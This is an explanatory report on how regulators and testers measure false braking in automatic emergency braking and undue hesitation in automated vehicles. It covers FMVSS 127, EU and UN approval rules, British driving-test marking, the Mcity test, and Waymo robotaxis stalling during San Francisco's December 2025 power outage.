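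UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152*, the equivalent international rule for cars and vans, came into force in January 2020 and does allow an off switch. To turn the system off, the driver must take at least two deliberate actions, and it turns itself back on the next time the car starts. The regulation also has an appendix for assessing how robust a system is against false reactions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, a supplement that took effect in September 2021 revised that appendix and added provisions for automatic deactivation. Regulators have not settled the matter, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention.

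In the United States, NHTSA considered replacing the false-activation tests with either manufacturers' documentation of their development process or stored data, but the final rule kept the tests. The main argument for either alternative is that four test conditions provide very little evidence of how often a car will brake falsely over years of driving.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of braking falsely each time it meets a harmless object, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The probability of n encounters without false braking is

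(1 − p)ⁿ

If a tester sees none in n trials, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate of false braking were any higher, the chance of recording none would be less than 5%.

| Trials without false braking | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
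| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 21,900 | 0.014%, or 1 in 7,300 |

(The approximation works poorly for very small n. For four trials it gives 75%, so the table uses the exact formula.)

A system that brakes for half of the harmless objects it meets could still complete one run in each of the four test conditions without braking falsely. Such a system would be very unlikely to reach the market, but the tests alone would not stop it.

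The last row is for a driver who passes 20 objects a day that might confuse the system, or 7,300 a year, and who would tolerate one false braking a year. Testers would need 21,900 runs without a false activation to show with 95% confidence that a system is at least this good. At five minutes a run, this would take 76 days around the clock. If the system braked falsely once, the bound would rise to about 4.7 / n, and they would need about 34,600 runs.

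Even that rate may feel high to the driver. If a real emergency happens once in ten years, the system brakes falsely ten times for every time it is needed, even though it handles 99.99% of harmless objects correctly. The same formula applies to the collision tests, where a few successful runs are equally weak evidence of reliability. But a car meets harmless objects every day and emergencies rarely, so a small error rate causes false braking much sooner than it causes a missed emergency.

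More runs over the same plate would not solve the problem, because a system that ignores the plate once will probably ignore it a thousand times and may still brake for a bridge. The standard's test conditions leave out many such situations. Testers use a dry, straight, even track in clear weather, without overhead signs or bridges. The only stationary objects allowed within 7.4 metres of the car's path are those that the test calls for.

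Cars already on the road meet a much wider range of situations. At 20 encounters a day, a fleet of 10,000 cars would produce 21,900 encounters in less than three hours. This makes stored data attractive, but someone would still have to decide which activations were false, and customers would be testing the system.

### False braking on the road

The trucking magazine Land Line, in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026), describes an investigation that NHTSA opened in May 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks. Drivers had filed 18 complaints that the brakes activated with no obstacle on the road. In some cases the truck came to a complete stop in its lane, which is especially dangerous because drivers behind have no reason to expect it. The investigation was still active in November 2026.

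Calculating a rate from the eighteen complaints would require the number of trucks and the distance they drove. The true number of false activations is probably higher, since a driver who is frightened but unhurt may not file a complaint. But some complaints might concern braking for something the driver did not notice.

When US regulators asked for comments on requiring AEB in heavy trucks, drivers described false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. Standard 127 does not apply to heavy trucks, and Land Line quotes a truckers' representative who warns against assuming that what works on a car will work on a truck. But the standard's test conditions exclude features present in both examples, so a car could have the same weakness and still pass.

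### A deadline that may move to 2031

The standard gave large manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, and small ones an extra year. When NHTSA adopted it, the agency described the technology as "now mature enough to require". The insurers' research group IIHS (2024) welcomed the rule but thought manufacturers did not need so long.

The manufacturers objected from the start. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the Alliance and several companies asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. NHTSA granted parts of their petitions that November but left the rule largely unchanged. The Alliance went to court on 17 January 2025. Three days later, the new Trump administration ordered a freeze on recent regulations. At the end of February, the court put the case on hold while the government reviewed the rule. None of this changed the 2029 deadline.

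On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The head of the agency explained in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Despite the announcement's title, the delay is still a proposal, and the public will have 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register.

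The evidence NHTSA gives for the delay concerns missed braking. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is still asking for data on false braking, including the safety risks of unexpected braking.

John Bozzella, the head of the Alliance, argues that without substantial changes the standard would make cars with AEB drive unpredictably and erratically, according to a Reuters story in French on Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and opposes any weakening of the requirements. The standard's four false-activation conditions cannot show whether Bozzella is right, because his prediction is about how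 often cars will brake falsely once they have to meet the collision tests at higher speeds.

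## Driving licences and approval rules: marking undue hesitation

Learner drivers can also be too cautious, and examiners had to decide how to mark such hesitation long before anyone tested a self-driving car. A learner who waits at a junction until the road is empty in both directions is unlikely to hit anyone but holds up everyone behind. In Britain, this can be enough to fail the test. The rules for approving automated vehicles also mention the problem but rarely specify how much delay is too much.

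### How the British test marks hesitation

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the driving test in Great Britain. Its *Guide to assessment and marking* sets out three grades of mistake for examiners to use. A driving fault falls short of the standard of a safe and competent driver. A serious fault is potentially dangerous or breaks the law, and a dangerous fault puts people or property in actual danger. A candidate fails with one serious or dangerous fault, or with 16 driving faults.

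The headings examiners mark include progress, which covers appropriate speed and undue hesitation. The guide gives an example of undue hesitation for each grade.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Driving fault | Misjudging the traffic and staying put although the way is clear |
| Serious fault | Coming to a stop and waiting although the candidate could safely go |
| Dangerous fault | Unlikely, unless the delay encourages other road users to put themselves at risk |

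The first two examples are so similar that the examiner has to judge how bad the delay was. The government's guide to test results, *Car driving test*, adds common cases such as driving well below the speed limit on a clear road or waiting for another driver who has clearly given way.

A candidate who refused to leave the test centre would make no mistakes in steering or observation, but should still fail for a serious fault in the "progress" category. Good marks elsewhere would not help, because examiners judge each fault as if the rest of the drive were perfect. A weighted sum like SafeBench's would let those marks make up for the lack of progress.

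The progress heading also corrects a bias in counting faults that favours slow drivers, who reach fewer junctions in the same time and so have fewer chances to make a mistake. Examiners can treat a repeated driving fault as serious, so a candidate who hesitates a little at every junction may fail well before the sixteenth fault.

The guide sets no minimum speed or maximum wait. It says speed limits are not targets, and that slowing down for a narrow residential street is not a fault. This works because the examiner is in the car and can see whether a gap was safe. An automated test would need to define a safe gap in advance.

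Hesitation is a common fault but not a leading reason for failing. The magazine Auto Express reports that examiners had recorded 3,033,495 driving faults for undue hesitation since 2018, and 3,359,605 for speed under the progress heading, which was the second most common driving fault. Neither appears in *Top 10 reasons for failing the driving test in Great Britain*, which covers April 2024 to March 2025, so examiners probably treat most hesitation as minor.

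The list does include some hesitation under another name. Waiting at a green light when the junction is clear counts as a fault in responding to traffic lights, the fifth most common reason for failing. The number of candidates who fail for waiting too long is therefore higher than the progress heading alone would suggest. (The agency's figures on common faults do not count as official statistics, according to DVSA's *Car driving tests with zero faults and top 10 faults data*.)

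### Laws against blocking traffic

Drivers who have passed their test can still break the law by going too slowly. Section 22400 of the California Vehicle Code forbids impeding the normal and reasonable movement of traffic by driving slowly or stopping on the road, unless doing so is necessary for safety or to obey the law.

The exception protects a driver who slows down in fog, but it is difficult to apply to software that classifies every busy junction as unsafe, because someone has to decide whether the caution was necessary or the software misjudged the risk. The law also does not apply to a car that stays in a legal parking space, because its purpose is to protect other people's progress.

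### EU rules: a figure for acceleration but not for delay

The EU approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The regulation requires the system to be able to perform the entire driving task, which rules out a car that cannot drive at all. The system must also obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates, including any law against blocking traffic.

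A more direct clause requires the system to adapt to the surrounding traffic, for example by "avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic". The next clause gives the highest priority to protecting human life. On motorways, the vehicle must not "unnecessarily decelerate" before it moves into an exit lane, and must change lanes "without undue delay". These motorway rules address the cautious car that Feng and colleagues describe, which waits for a longer gap and misses its exit.

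None of these clauses includes a number. Approval authorities may test any of the performance requirements, so they could fail a hesitant vehicle, but they would have to decide for themselves how much delay is undue.

The regulation is much more exact about pulling out too soon. For turns across traffic, it assumes that an approaching driver with the right of way needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, that driver covers about 21 metres while reacting and 32 while braking. The automated vehicle therefore has to leave a gap of at least 53 metres, or 3.8 seconds. The parameters for turning set no upper limit on the gap, so a vehicle that waits for a one-minute gap also satisfies them.

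The regulation also limits peak acceleration to 2.4 m/s², forward and sideways combined, for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, unless specific traffic rules provide otherwise. It allows higher values in emergencies. The performance requirements set no figure for average speed or completion time, the other two measures in the four-car example. A parked car therefore always meets the only one of the three measures that has a number.

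Even the regulation's indicative safety target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation favours slow vehicles. The target equals one death per 500 million km for a vehicle averaging 50 km/h and one per 100 million km for a vehicle averaging 10 km/h, so the slower vehicle can cause five times as many deaths over the same distance and still meet it. A vehicle standing still with its system switched on adds hours without covering any distance. The Commission offers the figure only as an example, and manufacturers may use a different measure.

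### Valet parking tests that require a finished trip

In March 2026 the EU added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space and back. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for the approval of such cars in unlimited numbers. It requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid "any negative effect on safety and traffic flow", and describes tests that a motionless car would fail.

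In one test, the car has to drive from the hand-over point to its parking space, and in another it has to drive back. In a third, testers place a small object in the car's path and later remove it. The car must stop for the object and continue once the way is clear, so a car that stops but never restarts would fail the second half of the test.

The last step of the parking test is to wait until the trip is finished, but the instructions do not say how long to wait. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so it can add a deadline. Authorities could choose different deadlines, so a car that creeps around a car park might pass in one country and fail in another.

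### The UN regulation and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the rules will take effect as Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027.

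Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic. Such a rule can make hesitation worse if people read it too strictly. A car joining a motorway often makes another driver slow down slightly, and if that counted as disruption, the safest way to comply would be to wait on the slip road. Waiting also disrupts traffic, but it delays the drivers behind the car rather than those on the motorway.

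In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance clarifying that normal interaction with traffic does not break the rule, even when others have to adjust their speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The examples include using a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. The need for such guidance suggests that the rule is a general duty rather than a numerical limit.

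The regulation as a whole also depends less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after approval, according to a co-chair of the group that drafted it (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). Monitoring could reveal how often vehicles hold up traffic, but only if manufacturers are asked to report it.

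Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally without human control, which rules out a vehicle that cannot travel. The Act also requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This comparison covers only safety, so an automated vehicle that drove safely but hesitated at every junction could meet the standard, even though a learner who did the same could fail the British driving test.

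### Mcity's driving test for automated vehicles

Mcity, a test facility at the University of Michigan, has proposed a driving test that would assess hesitation. In *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, Mcity's director, Peng (2020), argues that a safe vehicle is unacceptable if it does not use safe opportunities to turn or merge, because it impedes traffic and may provoke other drivers into unsafe behaviour.

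The full test has three parts: common risky situations, a wide range of ordinary driving tasks, and rare extreme cases. The second part, called behaviour competence, draws on a list of 50 scenarios, such as roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. Testers pick the scenarios that the vehicle will meet where it will operate. They run each one several times with random speeds and distances, so that developers cannot tune a vehicle to known tests. Every vehicle gets the same number of easy, moderate and hard cases.

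Safety is graded pass or fail, and a vehicle fails if it comes closer to another road user, in distance or time, than an agreed threshold. The vehicle also gets up to five stars for "roadmanship", which Peng measures by how closely its driving resembles normal human driving.

The proposal uses left turns across oncoming traffic as its example. Researchers observed 2,000 of these turns and found that every driver rejected gaps shorter than 3 seconds and accepted gaps longer than 7.5 seconds. Between those limits, the share who turned rose gradually. A rating can therefore deduct stars from a vehicle that keeps refusing gaps that all of these drivers accepted. Peng presents the numbers as rough examples, and they come from a single intersection with one speed limit.

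Roadmanship also covers harsh braking. In an earlier study of 107 drivers, deceleration stayed below 0.41 g for 99.9% of the time they were slowing down. Peng would penalise vehicles that often brake harder than this for no apparent reason. The threshold is about 4.0 m/s². This is almost the same as nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² and equal to the deceleration the EU regulation aims for when a vehicle has to bring itself to a safe stop.

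A motionless car would still pass on safety if nothing came near it, and it would get the lowest roadmanship rating. Peng does not propose a minimum number of stars, so the car would pass overall with a poor rating. Buyers could see the rating, but it would keep the car off the road only if a regulator required a minimum of, say, three stars.

A test of hesitation should also include cases in which the vehicle could simply drive on, such as when a pedestrian crosses far ahead, because a vehicle that stops in such a case is too cautious. Peng separates these out as "trivial" cases. Leaving them out of a safety test is sensible, since they don't show whether a vehicle can avoid a collision.

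### Counting incomplete missions

In Traffic Technology Today, Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport research organisation TRL, lists six groups of measures for automated vehicles. One group is incomplete missions, which includes unfinished trips, system failures, stops the vehicle makes to reduce risk, and handovers to a safety driver.

Simpson counts these events because something unsafe may have caused or followed them, not because the passenger failed to arrive. The measure would still catch some degenerate solutions. If testers assign a car 100 trips and it never moves, all 100 are incomplete. A car that stops before every difficult junction also scores badly. But a car that crawls to its destination has a perfect record, however many people it delays, and so does a parked car if testers count only the trips it has started.

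TRL wanted measures that do not encourage bad driving and that developers cannot manipulate. Simply counting incomplete missions makes both hard to achieve. When a sensor fails, the vehicle should usually stop, but a developer who loses points for every stop has a reason to let it keep driving. Testers could reduce this problem by recording why each vehicle stopped and whether it was able to continue.

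Much of the data needed should already exist for vehicles approved in the EU. The 2022 regulation requires the system to record every stop made to reduce risk, every system failure and every lane change it abandons. Dividing the number of these events by the number of trips would give a rough measure of how reliably the vehicle takes people to their destinations.

### Who pays for a hesitant car

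One could argue that regulators should deal only with safety and leave performance to the market. Nobody will buy a car that does not move, and a robotaxi company loses money while its cars sit still. Passengers also differ in how much delay they will accept for a gentler ride, and companies can adjust to these preferences faster than regulators can.

This argument works well for the parked car but less well for one that is merely slow, because its passengers bear only part of the cost. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across a stream of traffic in which vehicles arrive at random, one every six seconds on average. If q is the number of vehicles per second and T is the shortest gap the car will accept, its average wait in seconds is

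(e^(qT) − 1) / q − T

| Shortest gap accepted | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 3 s |
| 7.5 s | 7 s |
| 10 s | 16 s |
| 15 s | 52 s |
| 20 s | 142 s |

A car that requires 15 seconds instead of 7.5 waits about 45 seconds longer. If five cars are stuck behind it, their occupants lose almost four minutes between them. The passenger may think a cautious ride is worth the extra 45 seconds, but the people behind get no benefit and have no say. When the car is empty, for example on its way to a parking space, it has no passenger to lose time.

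Liability can also encourage excessive caution. A manufacturer may have to pay for a collision, but is unlikely to have to pay for the delays its cars cause other drivers. It therefore has a financial reason to choose a longer gap than would be best for everyone on the road.

The case for a rule is stronger if hesitation also causes crashes. Peng notes that early automated vehicles were in more crashes than human-driven ones, and that other drivers often hit them from behind or from the side, in many cases while the automated vehicles were stopped. But Peng also gives two explanations that do not depend on how the automated vehicles drove: people fail to report many minor crashes between ordinary cars, and some drivers behave aggressively around automated ones. These statistics make it plausible that hesitation causes crashes, but they cannot show how many.

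A badly chosen rule could also do harm. If every car had to accept the gap an average driver accepts, some would have to turn when their sensors could not confirm that the road was clear. Human behaviour is also an imperfect standard. Dauner and colleagues found that recorded drivers often speed.

A limit at the far end of the human range avoids most of these problems. At the intersection Mcity observed, a rule could require a car to use gaps longer than 7.5 seconds whenever it can see that its path is clear. No human driver in the data would have broken this rule. In the traffic described above, a car that only just complied would wait seven seconds on average. Manufacturers could still compete over how briskly their cars drive within the limit. Regulators would need measurements from many more intersections before setting a national limit.

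## Robotaxis that stop in traffic: San Francisco in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars stopped nearly 1,600 times for two minutes or longer, and a few of them held up an ambulance and fire crews. A stopped car that blocks a junction doesn't count towards the crash rate unless something hits it.

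### The power cut of 20 December 2025

The power began to fail at 1:09 pm on a Saturday, after a fire at a substation. The outage peaked about two hours later and affected around 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Nearly a third of the city had no electricity, and traffic lights went dark along major roads.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a person to confirm that it has made the safest choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and says they worked well in smaller outages.

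According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a remote helper advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it, and the car then usually proceeds by itself. On 20 December, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some stood in traffic waiting for an answer.

Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it has about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for its whole fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each helper on duty (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

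Such a system can fall behind quickly. Suppose, for example, that each request takes a minute, so 70 helpers can answer 70 a minute. Cars hardly wait when 60 requests arrive each minute, but at 80 the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 15 minutes, a new request has 150 ahead of it and waits more than two minutes.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, which may also have prolonged the delays. Helpers would then need to free certain cars first, and that is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

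CBS News reported a different cause, a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from their base. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Both could have contributed, but they need different remedies, because hiring more helpers doesn't help a car that can't reach them. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

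Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next day. Gizmodo notes that pictures of cars stuck in junctions circulated alongside pictures of cars at the side of the road, which made the failure look worse than it was.

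### How many cars stopped, and for how long

The figure of nearly 1,600 stops comes from Waymo data that city officials cited at the hearing on 2 March 2026. It covers stops of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the hearing. That figure must count stops rather than cars, because Waymo had just over 800 vehicles in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. If all of them were on the road, they averaged about two long stops each.

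Waymo also says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. That is between four and five crossings for every long stop, although some of the stops may not have been at dark junctions.

The total delay is unknown. At two minutes each, 1,600 stops add up to 53 hours, but this is a minimum because it counts even an hour-long stop as two minutes. City supervisors asked how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, and Waymo declined to say.

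People had to retrieve cars by hand after at least 63 of the long stops, or about 4%. First responders moved at least two of the cars. SFCTA also lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and took full responsibility for what it called communication gaps. City agencies had struggled to reach the company, and in one case waited almost an hour for a response. Both sides agreed that Waymo relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

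### Why a car that is unsure stops

Stopping is usually a sensible response to uncertainty, since a stationary car cannot run into anyone, and waiting half a minute for advice is only a small inconvenience to other drivers. When a car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation.

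But a stop that poses little risk at the kerb can keep an ambulance from a patient if the car is in the only open lane of a street. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify it as level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

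The risk also depends on how many cars stop at once. Human drivers who hesitate at a dark traffic light mostly do so independently. Hundreds of robotaxis run the same software and share the same helpers, so one unusual event can make many of them stop together and block traffic across a district, even if the check they stop for would be harmless for a single car.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote assistance, including a requirement for a backup in case of catastrophic failures.

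Waymos got stuck in large numbers again on 4 July 2026, this time without a power cut. Heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of them near the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge and needed a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car waiting in a jam with everyone else is behaving normally, but it becomes an obstacle once its battery is empty. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the mayor then contacted the state about what it could do.

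### Crash rates that leave out the stops

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The last row of the table comes from a separate study by the insurers' research group IIHS, which counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the percentage, and Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates.

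| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, five areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Serious injury or death, five areas | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Reportable to police, four cities, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less. The differences are large, and the IIHS study reached a similar conclusion using its own method. Waymo also adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the injury rates it adds an estimate of the crashes that people never report. Its comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways.

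A parked fleet could not have produced these rates, but a car that does drive can still stop where it should not.

Waymo counts only crashes in which its own vehicle made contact with something. This is reasonable because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that made no contact. But if a robotaxi stops in a lane and two other cars collide while steering around it, Waymo's crash rate does not include that collision. The rate also leaves out a delay to an ambulance, even if the delay harms the patient.

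The types of crash give a hint about the effect of stopping. Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the roughly 169 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96%. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human ones.

This fits Peng's observation that other drivers often hit automated vehicles from behind, but it is weak evidence that hesitation causes such crashes, because the totals don't show which vehicle struck the other or whether the Waymo had stopped unexpectedly. Even if hesitation does cause some rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars still have about half as many in total as human drivers.

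State crash data are less certain because of gaps in reporting. The Frisc found that Waymo had not told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about a six-car crash in January 2025 that killed a person in another car and damaged the Waymo, although it had reported collisions with a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner. Waymo's published rates use federal crash reports instead. IIHS's findings favour Waymo, but it says the federal monitoring system also needs improvement.

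### San Francisco's proposed limits on stops

Three months before the outage, the city's transportation authority proposed measuring stops as well as crashes. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) would let a company expand in five stages, from testing with a safety driver to operating a capped fleet at any hour and in any area. At each stage, the company would have to stay below limits on crashes and several other events, including unplanned stops. An unplanned stop counts if the car stays in a travel lane when road conditions require traffic to flow, so waiting in a jam does not count.

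The table gives the limits per 100 million miles for entering the first driverless stage and the last commercial one.

| Event | First driverless stage | Last stage | Last limit as a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned stop over 2 minutes | 500,000 | 12,500 | one per 8,000 miles |
| Unplanned stop over 15 minutes | 50,000 | 1,300 | one per 77,000 miles |
| Retrieval by a person or tow truck | 7,000 | 200 | one per 500,000 miles |
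| Obstruction of first responders | 7,000 | 200 | one per 500,000 miles |

A fleet that never left its depot would have no unplanned stops, but it could not advance, because each new stage also requires a minimum distance, which is five million driverless miles for the last stage. This paired criterion is loose because the framework sets no requirement for completed trips or travel time, so empty cars could drive the required miles by circling a quiet district.

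The outage shows how much a regulator's result depends on the period it averages over. Waymo had driven 53.5 million miles in the Bay Area by the end of 2025 and 82.4 million by the end of June 2026, an average of about 160,000 miles a day over those six months. The next table gives rates per 100 million miles over these distances, counting only the 1,600 stops, 63 retrievals and three obstructions of 20 December.

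| Averaged over | Stops over 2 minutes (limit 12,500) | Retrievals (limit 200) | Obstructions (limit 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000,000 | 39,000 | 1,900 |
| 90 days | 11,100 | 440 | 21 |
| All Bay Area driving to the end of 2025 | 3,000 | 118 | 6 |

Over one day, Waymo exceeds the limit on long stops 80 times over. Over 90 days, the outage uses up about nine-tenths of that limit, and Waymo fails only on retrievals. Over its whole history in the area, it passes on all three. (The first two rows are somewhat too favourable, because the fleet was smaller in December than in the following six months. All three leave out events on other days.)

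Over 90 days, the obstructions score best, at about a tenth of the limit, although they did the most serious harm. A rate per mile counts three emergency crews blocked in one evening the same as three blocked over a season. A limit on the worst day, or on the number of cars stopped at once, would catch a failure like this one, just as a peak limit catches hard braking.

The framework can be too strict on a company that has driven few miles. SFCTA tested it on simulated data for an invented company. After 309,000 driverless miles, the company had made 63 long stops, well within the limit for its stage. It had also had one collision that damaged property but injured nobody. That amounted to 324 such collisions per 100 million miles, above the limit of 132, and put the company on provisional status. A company with one such collision needs to drive about 760,000 miles in total to get under the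 limit.

SFCTA calls its crash limits placeholders and would leave the final decision to the regulator's judgement. The framework is only a proposal, and San Francisco has little power over automated vehicles, which the state regulates.

### State and federal rules: reports without limits

Since January 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, has required companies to report vehicle stoppages and the obstructions they cause. But according to SFCTA, the companies asked for confidentiality, and the first public versions of the reports were heavily redacted. The commission had set no minimum standard for safety performance by September 2025, so a company could report any number of stops without breaking a limit.

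The DMV, which issues permits for the vehicles themselves, had no such standard either. It did not even require companies in commercial service to report the distance they drove, which is needed to calculate a rate.

Both agencies looked into the outage. The DMV said it was drafting rules to ensure that remote drivers meet high standards of "safety, accountability and responsiveness". A state law, Assembly Bill 1777, covers how companies communicate with first responders and respond to emergency geofences, which are electronic boundaries around places that cars must avoid. At the hearing, a deputy fire chief described a Waymo that entered a geofenced emergency scene, so a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it.

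The DMV can also act without relying on a numerical limit. In November 2026 it ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

Federal rules require companies to report collisions, but not unplanned stops, traffic violations or obstructions of first responders. But on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) warned all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Its letter describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA said that emergency scenes are not rare exceptions, and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

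The letter sets no limit on how often or how long a vehicle may block responders, and no deadline for a solution. In it, NHTSA asks developers to attend meetings by the end of the month and says it will use its enforcement powers against those that leave significant safety problems unsolved. Carrier Management notes that the agency named no companies or incidents, but that local media had reported a Waymo in Dallas partly blocking fire trucks' route in late May.

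NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun to develop national performance standards for automated vehicles. By law these standards must be objective, so they may include numerical limits. Of the measures officials have put forward so far, only San Francisco's proposal sets a numerical limit on stops.

### Pressure to drive more decisively

Waymo responded to the outage by making its cars request remote assistance less often. It said it would send them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". At the hearing in March, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said Waymo could now send notice of an outage to the whole fleet, after which cars at dark traffic lights would not need to contact remote assistance.

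This removes the cause of the backlog but also a safety check. The 7,000 crossings are too few to show how much the check matters. Even if none of them led to a crash, the formula for a clean test record gives a 95% upper bound on the crash rate of 3 / 7,000, or about one crash in 2,300 crossings. A person had also confirmed some of those crossings, so not all of them show how the cars manage alone.

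Other complaints concern cars that were not cautious enough. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some vehicles had illegally passed stopped school buses. SFist (2026) summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents, in which Waymo's cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians and drove into flooded streets.

None of these reports establishes that Waymo's cars broke more rules because the company made them drive more assertively. The change after the outage cannot explain the school bus violations, because the recall came first. The change applies to dark traffic lights, so it does not obviously explain what happened in the construction zones either.

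The same fleet can be both too timid and too bold. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that first responders told regulators Waymo's performance was "backsliding", and complained of both traffic violations and cars freezing on active roads. A car that does not recognise an emergency scene may drive into it or stop in front of the fire engine. Making the car more assertive would prevent some of these stops but cause it to drive into more scenes, while better recognition would reduce both failures. A regulator who counted only stops would reward the assertive car, just as one who counts only crashes may reward the timid one.

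### No figures for human drivers

Nobody has published a comparable rate of unplanned stops for human drivers. They also break down, run out of fuel, double-park and block junctions, and some hold up ambulances. Waymo can compare its crashes with human ones because the police record crashes, but there is no similar record of cars that stop in a lane for two minutes and then drive on.

Waymo blames the city-wide gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights, and says only that its own delays contributed. That may be true, but checking it requires knowing how many human drivers blocked junctions that afternoon, as well as how many robotaxis stopped.

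Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). These tickets record illegal parking, so they can't be used to count how often the cars froze in traffic.

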